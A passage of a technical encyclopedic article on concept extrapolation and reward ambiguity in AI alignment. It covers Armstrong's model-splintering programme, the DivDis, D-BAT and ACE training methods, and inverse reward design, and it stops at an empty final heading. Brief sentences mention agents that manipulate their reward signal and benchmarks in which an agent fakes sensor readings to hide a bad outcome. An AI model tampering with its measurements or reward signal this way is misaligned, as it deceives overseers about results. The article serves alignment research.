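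Some concepts have survived past changes of model. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that energy has a clear successor in relativity, while the everyday notion of temperature has two, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of warmth. The ancient elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics. His favourite moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He thinks this path was fairly straight, though it went well beyond what the phrase's writers intended. However, extending the principle this way helped shape the values of the people who now call it a success, and Armstrong concedes that judging whether an extension went well relies on values that themselves need extending.

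The programme resembles coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal by Yudkowsky in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong described the difference in the comments on *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022). He said that Yudkowsky's method extrapolates the person and then derives values from the result, while his own extends features and concepts from one model to another and can start without any knowledge of human psychology.

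Armstrong divides the work into producing candidate extensions and choosing between them. Suppose an AI learns its goal from videos of happy people. "Make videos of happy people" fits the data perfectly, but "make people happy" fits far better than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, so an AI with a good world model should be able to find it. Armstrong thinks most of the problem is solved once both goals are on the list. A person could then pick the right one, or the AI could maximise a cautious combination of their rewards, such as $\log R_1 + \log R_2$. The combination is a good deal worse than the right answer, because if each reward is proportional to the resources spent on it, the AI spends half its resources on videos.

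Armstrong told AXRP that asking humans is a stopgap for today's systems and won't work for AIs much more capable than people. Such AIs would have to extend human concepts using an idealised version of human feedback, people's preferences about their own preferences, or some other method not yet worked out. An agent that stays inside the agreement region doesn't need any of these methods, but it gives up whatever good lies outside that region.

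### Objections

The researcher Koen Holtman objected that Armstrong's framework conflates leaving the training distribution, which happens to a system, with refining a model, which the system does to itself. For example, a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs leaves its training distribution when it meets a white cat, but its features and probabilities stay the same. In most machine learning systems, the set of features never changes. The distinction affects prevention because builders can control or monitor the environment to guard against unfamiliar inputs, and can restrict how the system changes its own model to guard against dangerous refinements.

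Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one case might carry over to the other, and Holtman agreed that the remedies may be similar after the damage has occurred. Armstrong's definitions allow for both events, because a larger set $E^*$ with the same features counts as a refinement. But Holtman's point still matters for detection, because an agent that looks for rival interpretations only when it revises its model will classify the white cat as a dog without looking for any.

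Holtman prefers to define the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, which no refinement removes. This prevents that kind of splintering, but it brings back de Blanc's worry about agents that manipulate the signal.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, challenged the appeal to simplicity. He wants his bank balance to be high. An AI could take the obvious reading, that he always wants this, or it could conclude that he wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. The blockchain keeps growing, so new versions of this problem keep arising. Past that length the two readings no longer agree on anything, so the AI can't be cautious by acting only where they do.

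Armstrong replied that a real reversal would show in what Filan says and does, that people asked about it would reject it, and that programmers could add a rule against unexplained reversals. He did not want to rely on complexity alone. He also argued that odd extensions tend to cancel out, since for each one that reverses Filan's wish, another doubles it. Averaging the two leaves a positive wish half as strong as the original. But this helps only an agent that averages, because under unanimity the reversed reading still rules out anything that raises the balance. Armstrong called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method".

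He has a more promising way to decide which features should count. An image of a zero above another zero could be identified by its upper digit, its lower digit, or any curve in either digit. New, unlabelled images show which of these features can appear without the others. If the agent sees many images of a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "upper digit" and "lower digit". This narrows the list without a general theory of simplicity, but only for features that have already appeared separately in something the agent has seen. A later training method, ACE, builds on this use of unlabelled data.

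The map $q$ raises a similar problem, because the definition of a refactoring takes it as given. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), by a category theorist, studies which changes of model the formalism should allow and concludes that Armstrong had not settled the matter. The formalism handles a new model that adds to the old one without contradicting it, but has trouble when the agent changes its mind about how the world works, even in an ordinary Bayesian update. The paper suggests replacing the yes-or-no relation between old and new worlds with a joint probability distribution from which both models can be recovered. With the right definition, researchers might be able to prove that certain ways of updating a model are safe, or that they can't be. Armstrong's slides list some of the same weaknesses, and he told AXRP that he didn't know whether the formalism was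 useful except as a tool for thinking.

Holtman also doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every bad situation. He thought such measures were good at suppressing many kinds of failure but offered no guarantee. Armstrong answered that he was thinking about how an agent could handle these situations automatically, and that detection is a matter of degree. Automatic handling is a reasonable research aim, but an agent that acts freely whenever it detects no disagreement will still do so in the bad situations it misses.

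A commenter on the company's launch announcement asked how Armstrong would know that he had solved the problem. Armstrong compared this to planning a moon landing in 1968, when NASA could test many parts of the plan but not the whole. He would want an AI that did well wherever people could test it fully, for instance by running a school from a list of moral principles. He would also want strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations, to examine the system with interpretability tools, and to see determined attempts to break the method fail. The commenter thought alignment researchers already wanted most of this, and doubted that the theoretical part would be any easier than understanding how machines generalise at all. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel.

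## Training classifiers to find rival interpretations

Several methods for training image and text classifiers are also based on Armstrong's idea that unlabelled images can show which features sometimes occur separately. The classifier learns its goal from labelled *source data*. The *target data*, which are usually unlabelled, come from the situations where it will later be used.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could learn to recognise either the animal or the background, and both would give the right label for every source photograph. This is a *complete spurious correlation*, in which a feature (here the background) matches the intended label on every source example but not on every target example. The two interpretations give different labels for a photograph of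 a cow in a desert. Even if that photograph is unlabelled, a training method can look for a pair of classifiers that agree on all the source photographs and disagree on this one.

### Why ordinary ensembles produce near-copies

The obvious way to get several candidates is to train an ensemble, usually by training the same network several times from different random starting points. But neural networks have a *simplicity bias*: when several features predict the label equally well, a network trained in the standard way tends to use the one that is easiest to learn and ignore the rest. If grass is easier to recognise than a cow, every member of the ensemble is likely to learn to recognise grass.

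Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) show in *Agree to Disagree* how strong this bias can be. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that each digit always had the same colour in training. A standard network learned the colours and almost nothing about the shapes, so when they tested it on digits in random colours, it got 12.3% right, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The members of an ensemble can also all rely on the same blend of features. On a toy problem with three input features, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained classifiers all used a roughly equal mix of the three, so none of them represented an interpretation based on a single feature.

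More recent work on larger models supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares adapters, small trainable additions to a large network, that help predict brain activity and were trained from 15 random seeds. The parameter changes from two seeds were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but their effects on the features used for prediction agreed at 0.86. The part of a prediction unique to one seed had essentially no correlation with the brain data. In *Speed is Confidence* (2026), three hypotheses inside a puzzle-solving network converged on the same solution even when each had its own complete set of reasoning parameters.

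*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that reward models, which score a language model's answers, disagree more on unfamiliar data when they are built from separately pretrained networks than when they share one. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing the random seed alone could change behaviour on stress tests, so ensemble members aren't identical, but their differences need not correspond to different things a person might have meant.

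An agent that acts where its candidate interpretations agree is in danger if they are near-copies, because near-copies agree almost everywhere. A single classifier's confidence can't replace candidates that differ. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a spurious feature also bases its uncertainty on that feature, so it can be highly confident about inputs it gets wrong.

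### DivDis: heads that predict independently

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or *heads*, on top of shared layers that extract features. Each head $f_i$ is a candidate interpretation. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \big[E(f_i) + \beta\,B(f_i)\big] + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the builders choose. The term $E$ penalises a head for mistakes on the source labels. The term $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$:

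$$I(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so this term is zero when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent.

Suppose there are 100 target photographs and each of two heads labels 50 of them "cow". If the heads always give the same label, their mutual information is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is the maximum. If each of the four combinations of labels appears 25 times, so that the heads agree on half the photographs, the mutual information is zero. Heads that always give opposite labels also score 0.69, which is useful because a head could disagree with another on every target photograph by reversing its answers while still using the same feature.

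A head that labels every target photograph "cow" is also independent of all the other heads. The term $B$ discourages this by penalising a head whose overall label proportions differ from what the builders expect, such as the proportions in the source data.

After training, DivDis ranks the target inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that predicts those labels most accurately.

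Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto photographs of water and land. In the usual training set, about 5% of the birds are on the wrong background. Lee and colleagues removed these exceptions so that bird type and background were perfectly correlated. They measured worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

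| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single standard classifier | 7.0% |
| Plain ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble of two, choosing a member with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

Guessing would get 50%. Using labels to choose a member barely helped the plain ensemble, presumably because neither member classified birds well. With four target labels, DivDis also beat two methods that used 128 labels to retrain all or part of a network.

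The researchers derive a bound on how many labels are enough to choose a head. If there are $N$ heads, the best has an error rate lower than the next best by $\Delta$, and the builders accept a probability $\delta$ of choosing wrongly, then

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

randomly chosen labels suffice. With two heads, a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, this gives 36 labels. Twenty heads need only 54, because the number of heads enters through a logarithm. The gap matters much more, and reducing it to 0.1 raises the requirement for two heads to 877. The bound is pessimistic for an agent that asks about inputs where the heads disagree, since with two heads and two classes every such label favours one of them. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck, one label was enough to identify the better head when DivDis chose the question, while random questions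 took up to 32.

Outside constructed datasets, the gains can be smaller. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. Lee and colleagues measured how well classifiers recognised the condition in patients without a drain, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DivDis scored 0.737, against 0.717 for standard training.

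### D-BAT: models that oppose each other

D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini and colleagues developed at about the same time, asks for as much disagreement as possible. It trains a first model $h_1$ in the ordinary way. It then trains a second, $h_2$, to fit the source labels while disagreeing with $h_1$ on target inputs. For two classes, the penalty on each target input is

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

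where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that $h_1$ assigns to class 0, and so on. If both models are 90% sure of "cow", the penalty is about 1.7. If the second is 90% sure of "camel" instead, it is about 0.2. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found this unstable.

The correct target labels are unknown, but suppose that some function is right on both the source and the target data. Then, on the target data, $h_1$'s error can't be greater than its disagreement with the model that differs from it most while still fitting the source data. Training $h_2$ to be that model gives an estimate of how wrong $h_1$ could be in the worst case.

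The D-BAT paper also considers a simple case in which two features, such as colour and shape, predict the source label equally well. It proves that if the first model uses only colour, the second model that best satisfies D-BAT's objective uses only shape. The proof depends on the target data containing the features in new combinations.

On the coloured digits, the better of D-BAT's two models reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for standard training. On the images that joined a digit to a car or truck, D-BAT raised accuracy in recognising the vehicle from chance level (50%) to 73.3%. That accuracy reached only 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles.

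D-BAT can also introduce its own shortcut. If the target photographs come from a different camera, for example, the second model could learn to go by the background but reverse its answer for the new camera. It would then fit the source labels and disagree with the first model on all the target photographs without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to find diverse features when distinguishing source data from target data is the easier task.

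### ACE: disagreement on only some inputs

Both methods make an assumption about how often the interpretations conflict. If 20 out of 100 target photographs show an animal on the wrong background, a head for animals and a head for backgrounds should agree on the other 80. D-BAT would penalise them for each of those agreements, and DivDis would penalise them because their predictions are still correlated. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that encourages disagreement on only some of the target inputs.

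They define the *mix rate* as the share of target inputs on which the intended concepts $C_1, \dots, C_F$ do not all give the same label:

$$r = \Pr_{x \sim p_T}\big[C_i(x) \neq C_j(x) \text{ for some } i, j\big],$$

where $p_T$ is the distribution of target inputs. In the example, the mix rate is 0.2.

ACE (short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") needs only a lower bound on this rate. Two heads can disagree in two ways, with the first answering 0 and the second 1, or the reverse. At each step of training, ACE ranks a batch of target inputs by how probable the current heads make the pattern (0, 1), selects the top $k$, and trains the heads as if that pattern were the correct answer for those inputs. It does the same for (1, 0) and ignores the remaining target inputs. If $\ell$ is the negative log-probability that a head $\theta$ gives to a label, the loss on the target data is

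$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in \text{Top}(0,1)} \big[\ell(0 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x, \theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in \text{Top}(1,0)} \big[\ell(1 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x, \theta_2)\big].$$

For a batch of 64 images and a lower bound of 0.1 split evenly between the two patterns, $k$ is 3. The heads start out slightly different by chance, and ACE amplifies their differences where they are already greatest. Because ACE trains the heads to disagree confidently, it also pushes the boundaries between labels into the gaps between clusters of similar inputs. Daniels and colleagues assume the boundaries of human concepts lie in those gaps too.

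#### The proper-scoring argument

Their theoretical argument for ACE is that its loss is a *proper scoring rule*, which here means that no set of heads can get a lower loss than the correct set. For two concepts, they prove that ACE's target loss has this property exactly when the lower bound for each pattern of disagreement is no higher than the pattern's true frequency. D-BAT's loss has the property only when the mix rate is 1, and DivDis's loss has it only at the mix rate where the correct concepts are independent of each other, which is 0.5 if each concept divides the target data evenly.

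The table shows the penalty each method would give to the *correct* pair of heads in the cow and camel example. It assumes that each head is 99% confident and labels half the photographs "cow", that the two patterns of disagreement are equally common, and that ACE's lower bound is 0.2. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

| True mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 4.64 |
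| 0.2 | 0.18 | 3.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

ACE accepts the correct pair unless the bound exceeds the true rate, in which case it penalises the pair heavily.

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that training finds the correct heads, because wrong ones may score just as well. The standard training loss is also proper, but two copies of the background classifier get as low a loss on the source data as the correct pair.

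The proof also assumes that ACE ranks the whole target dataset at once, but in practice it ranks small batches. If the true mix rate is exactly 0.1 and images arrive at random, about 37% of 64-image batches contain fewer than three examples of a given pattern. In those batches, even a correct lower bound of 0.1 forces the heads into a false disagreement.

#### Tests at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets with complete spurious correlations, setting the mix rate of the target data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. They scored each method on how well its two heads matched both concepts, using the true labels to pair heads with concepts. With a lower bound of 0.1, ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1 but became less accurate as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above and poorly at lower ones.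 DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as the theory predicts.

A bound can therefore be too low as well as too high. To set the bound without target labels, the researchers suggest running ACE with several bounds and choosing the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen its loss on held-out data. This worked very well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones. But they used the true mix rates and test results to decide how much worsening to allow, and the search requires many training runs.

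On the original Waterbirds data, which include the exceptions, ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, about the same as DivDis's 67.7% given the variation between runs. The two methods differed more on the other interpretation, the background, which ACE identified correctly 90.7% of the time and DivDis 72.9%.

Simpler methods are available if the goal is only a good bird classifier and the training data contain exceptions. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) finds likely exceptions by altering each training image and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. Giving these images more weight raised worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, but training data with a complete correlation contain no exceptions to find.

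Aligned AI also used ACE in its CoinRun experiment. Tests of measurement tampering require a classifier to tell whether an agent faked sensor readings to hide a bad outcome. On one such benchmark, ACE came within 1% of the best method's score. On another, it beat the simple baselines but not the best method.

The two main limitations Daniels and colleagues name are that the results depend on the choice of lower bound and that disagreement alone may not lead to the intended concept. Heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant, as long as they fit the source labels. In the animal example, one head could treat tilted photographs differently from level ones, and this would count as a rival interpretation under ACE's loss.

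### Dependence on data and architecture

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. In their tests, they assumed that someone could always pick the best head, so any failure came from the candidate heads themselves.

They varied how often the digit and the vehicle conflicted in the unlabelled images. Each method worked best at a particular rate of conflict, and its accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Daniels and colleagues later found the same best rates. Changing the weight on disagreement or adding more heads did not make up for the loss. If the features never conflict in the unlabelled data, both methods end up guessing. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that compare several labelled environments. If the spurious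 feature relates to the label in the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the right features.

Next, Benoit and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the network. On Waterbirds with a complete correlation and on a dataset of household and office objects, switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered the score by up to 20 points. No combination was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark for image classifiers, didn't predict which combinations would do well. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using a ResNet, a common type of image network. With another, the simple network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

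Training more heads did not help either. On Waterbirds, D-BAT with its second-best network scored 57.1% whether it had two, three, four or five models, and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. With up to 64 heads, DivDis got worse.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone can't guarantee a good candidate. Suppose there are only two target photographs, and both show cows. One head could label both as camels, a second could label only the first as a cow, and a third could label only the second as a cow. No two heads agree on more than half the photographs, and no head gets more than half right. For larger target sets, there can be almost twice as many heads as photographs, with each pair agreeing on at most half the photographs and no head doing better than chance. When diverse training works, it is because the network also favours the kinds of features people care about.

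How useful extra heads are depends partly on their purpose. Lee and colleagues built images from four small pictures, any of which could predict the source label, and measured how well DivDis found each of the four features. Going from two heads to four improved accuracy on all of them, in one case from 66.5% to 75.1%. But accuracy on the hardest feature rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely above chance, so even four heads didn't capture all four interpretations. Someone choosing a single head doesn't need every rival if one head captures the intended interpretation, but an agent that acts only where the heads agree may still need the missing rival if its builders haven't decided which interpretation they want.

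ACE addresses part of the objection about unlabelled data. It can handle a wide range of mix rates without assuming an exact value, but a badly chosen bound still reduces accuracy. The tests by Daniels and colleagues don't address the other two objections. The tests used one standard image network and one standard language network for the realistic datasets, and two heads throughout. The number of disagreement patterns grows quickly with the number of heads, from 2 for two heads to 30 for five, so dividing a fixed lower bound equally among the patterns leaves very few examples for each.

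### Later methods

All three methods need unlabelled data in which the features no longer predict the same label, and researchers have tried to remove this requirement. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) trains models to disagree on the source examples that the ensemble finds hardest. The method saves computation by comparing only one random pair of models at each step and retraining only the last two layers of a large pretrained network. This made it possible to apply D-BAT's disagreement loss to the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet.

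An example can be hard without being ambiguous. A blurred cow on grass is hard to recognise, but it doesn't separate the "animal" interpretation from the "background" one. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to give the correct labels for clear images and to disagree on artificially blurred ones. This may help a system notice poor images, but blurring a photograph doesn't put the cow against a different background.

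*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) penalises similarity between models directly. On larger image classification networks, this penalty beat ensembles whose models differed only in random seed, a surprisingly strong baseline. The penalty did not appear to help language models, despite many variations. Training on difficult examples alone either led to the same solutions as a random ensemble or picked up spurious correlations. ACE and DivDis have worked on text classifiers, but on tasks where the researchers knew in advance that two particular interpretations existed.

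### Using every head to mark agreement

DivDis uses its heads to find one good classifier and then discards the rest. To find the agreement region, an agent would keep all the heads and run them on every new input. It could accept a label only if every head assigns that label a probability of, say, 95% or more, and otherwise treat the input as ambiguous.

Averaging the heads loses some of this information. If one head is 99% sure of "cow" and the other is 99% sure of "camel", the average is 50%, which is also the average when both heads are undecided. To detect unfamiliar inputs, Rubinstein and colleagues use a score that keeps the difference. For each of $C$ classes, it takes the highest probability that any model gives to that class, and then averages over the classes:

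$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \max_m p^m_c(x).$$

With two classes, two heads that confidently disagree score 0.99. But two uncertain heads score 0.5, the same as two heads that both confidently predict "cow", so the agent would still need a separate check that each head is confident.

The training method also affects how large the agreement region appears to be. If the correct heads would agree on 80 of 100 target photographs, DivDis pushes the heads towards agreeing on about 50, assuming that each labels half the photographs "cow". D-BAT pushes them towards agreeing on none. An agent using heads trained by either method would abstain far more often than it needed to. ACE with a bound of 0.1 requires disagreement on only ten photographs, but it may leave the heads in agreement on some of the other ten ambiguous ones, and the agent would then act on those. The Waterbirds results suggest that this is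 a real risk, since ACE's background accuracy was 74.0% with a bound of 0.1, compared with 90.7% with a bound of 0.5.

Errors also matter more when the decision depends on every head. In the better Waterbirds run, the bird head was right 92.8% of the time and the background head 90.7%, so at least one of them could be wrong on up to 16.5% of images. Each mistake could create a false disagreement or, worse, a false agreement.

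Rubinstein and colleagues found that an ensemble's diversity can vary widely with its settings. Of their five-model ensembles, the one that best detected corrupted images gave an average of five different labels even to ordinary ImageNet images, so it would almost never act under a unanimity rule. The ensemble that best detected unfamiliar kinds of object gave an average of 1.36 different labels to ordinary images and more than four to unfamiliar ones, which makes it much better suited to an agreement test.

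Builders with a few target labels can use them to narrow the set of heads without reducing it to one. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) gives each head a weight proportional to $\exp(-\mathcal{L}_k)$, where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the head's total loss on the target labels. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, a head with five more mistakes than another gets less than 1% of the other's weight. The paper uses the weights to average the heads' predictions, but an agent could instead drop heads below some weight and require agreement among the rest.

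Reweighting the heads can't produce an interpretation that none of them has learned, and heads that share an error will still agree on it. In one test, the heads were reward models and the new labels reflected people's judgements of which answers were harmless. Reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model trained specifically on such judgements reached 73.3%.

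## Inferring rival reward functions from a stated reward

Designers who write a reward by hand may have no labelled examples for training rival interpretations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the environment they had in mind. The agent then considers every other reward the designer could have meant.

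In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, where her reward works well. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava. But a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so her choice of reward is not evidence against such a penalty.

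### How likely each reward is

Each path has a list of features, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses, and a reward is a list of weights $w$ on those features. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, and let $\tilde\phi(v)$ be the average features an agent would collect in the training environment if it optimised the weights $v$. The probability that $w$ is what Alice really wanted is then

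$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(v)\big)\,dv}\; P(w).$$

The last factor, $P(w)$, is how plausible $w$ was before Alice wrote anything. The numerator is large when the behaviour her reward produced in training scores well under $w$. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every reward she might have written, so scoring all behaviour highly does not make a candidate more probable. Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards. If the resulting behaviours score 10 and 10 under $w$, each choice has probability 0.5. If they score 1 and 0, the better choice has probability 0.73 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 with $\beta = 5$. $\beta$ therefore represents how good a designer Alice is.

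No path in training crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the fraction. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the agent's beliefs about lava don't change, while its beliefs about dirt and grass become more precise.

The denominator is hard to compute because it requires solving a planning problem for every possible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. The other treats Alice's reward as $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour in training and applies *inverse reinforcement learning*, the standard way to infer a reward from behaviour.

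### The Lavaland experiment

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The paper counts the runs in which the robot touched lava.

In two simple versions, the robot could recognise each terrain. One of these had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one set read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so a robot that relied on the wrong set would head for the lava. In two harder versions, the robot received only 50 raw numbers for each cell and had no feature for lava. The designer used samples of dirt, grass and target to set the reward, either by fitting the reward directly to the numbers or by first training a classifier for those three terrains.

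The robot touched lava less often when it inferred rival rewards and planned cautiously than when it took the written reward literally. Every method did worse with the classifier, which was likely to misclassify at least one lava cell on a map as the target.

All the candidate rewards were linear, a serious restriction. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, there might be no linear reward that penalised lava without penalising the other terrains. The cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that were good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that doing better would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed.

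### The worst-case planner

To plan, the robot draws a sample of candidates $w_i$ and chooses the path with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i \big[w_i^\top \phi(\xi) - c_i\big].$$

Maximin depends on the reference points $c_i$, which set each candidate's zero point. If $c_i$ is candidate $i$'s score for staying put, the planner follows the unanimity rule and uses maximin to choose among the paths that pass. In a preliminary comparison, however, using the average features collected in training as the reference gave the best results. The new map may have no path with those features, so the robot can choose a path that some candidates rate below staying put.

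Even with the safer reference point, the planner can leave the region where the candidates agree in value. Suppose the sampled lava weights are −1, 0 and 1, and the robot can either cross one lava cell or take a detour that reduces its reward by 0.4. The reward for crossing minus the reward for the detour is −0.6, 0.4 or 1.4, so the robot takes the detour. If the detour reduces the reward by 1.5 instead, the differences are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the robot crosses the lava. A rule requiring the candidates' values to agree within 1 would forbid crossing, because they still differ by 2.

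The true penalty for lava might be 100, but the robot could not learn that from Alice's reward. Its caution about lava therefore depends only on its prior and the number of samples. If the prior is a normal distribution, the lowest of ten samples is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a thousand is about 3.2 below.

The robot can also take the minimum separately at each step. Suppose one candidate gives two unfamiliar terrains, lava and ice, weights of −1 and 1, while another gives them 1 and −1. A path that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both candidates, but adding up the minimum at each step gives −2. This stricter version was much more reliable in the preliminary comparison, probably because it needs only one sample that penalises lava and another that penalises ice, rather than a single sample that penalises both.

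### Which ambiguities matter

Candidate rewards can differ without recommending different actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which differences between rewards various kinds of data can't resolve, even in unlimited amounts, and which of those differences matter for a given use. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in that use.

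The best-known harmless difference is *potential shaping*. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each further step into the future. In CoinRun, this could mean adding points for approaching the coin and subtracting them for moving away. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every plan gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

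Two rewards can differ in many other ways and still have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that they do exactly when there is a function $\Psi$ such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality only for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the next state, which may be random, and $\Psi$ is the value of each state under the new reward. The worse actions can have any rewards that keep them worse.

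An agent looking for disagreement should therefore compare which plans the candidate reward functions favor, not the reward they give to each step. Otherwise a reward and its shaped version would look like rival goals. Armstrong's divergence measure compares plans, but it checks only whether the candidates share a best plan, and the unanimity rule also needs them to agree on how the other plans rank. If two candidates score three plans 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 5, both put the first plan on top, but if that plan is blocked, they disagree about which of the other two is better. A reward and its shaped version still agree under this stricter test, because shaping preserves the whole ranking.

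#### When the dynamics change

A difference between candidate reward functions that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose a delivery robot can take a bridge, which leads to a north gate or a south gate with equal probability, or a road to a depot. One candidate gives 4 points for reaching the north gate, the other gives 4 for the south gate, and both give 1 for the depot. The bridge is the better choice under both candidates, with an expected reward of 2. Then the city changes its one-way system, and the bridge leads to the north gate 90% of the time. Its expected reward is now 3.6 under the first candidate but 0.4 under the second, which makes the depot the better choice under the second.

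| Expected reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, "north" candidate | 2 | 3.6 |
| Bridge, "south" candidate | 2 | 0.4 |
| Road, either candidate | 1 | 1 |

Before the change, taking the bridge was best under both candidates, so no number of expert demonstrations could have distinguished them. After the change, taking the road is best under the "south" candidate. With the candidates weighted equally, Armstrong's measure rises from 0 to 0.3.

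Skalse and colleagues call this kind of difference *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average. They prove that, wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward can match the true one on average in the old environment and have any average at all in the new one. Potential shaping stays harmless under any dynamics, as long as the discount doesn't change.

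The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the learned reward depend only on the current state, to find one that gives the right behaviour under a range of dynamics. This removes unwanted shaping but doesn't help the delivery robot, because "at the north gate" and "at the south gate" are both states.

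Better data would help the robot. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between individual outcomes determine the reward of every transition that can occur in training, provided the mistakes people make follow a standard statistical pattern. One clear answer about the two gates might be enough. Even unlimited comparisons don't determine the reward for lava if lava can't occur in training.

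Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone can completely eliminate ambiguity about the reward outside very narrow domains. They add that inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how people act on their preferences, and that any such model will be partly wrong. Learning the model together with the reward doesn't solve this, they argue, citing impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann, who found that a preference for simple explanations never rules out degenerate ones.

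### Learning and using a set of rewards

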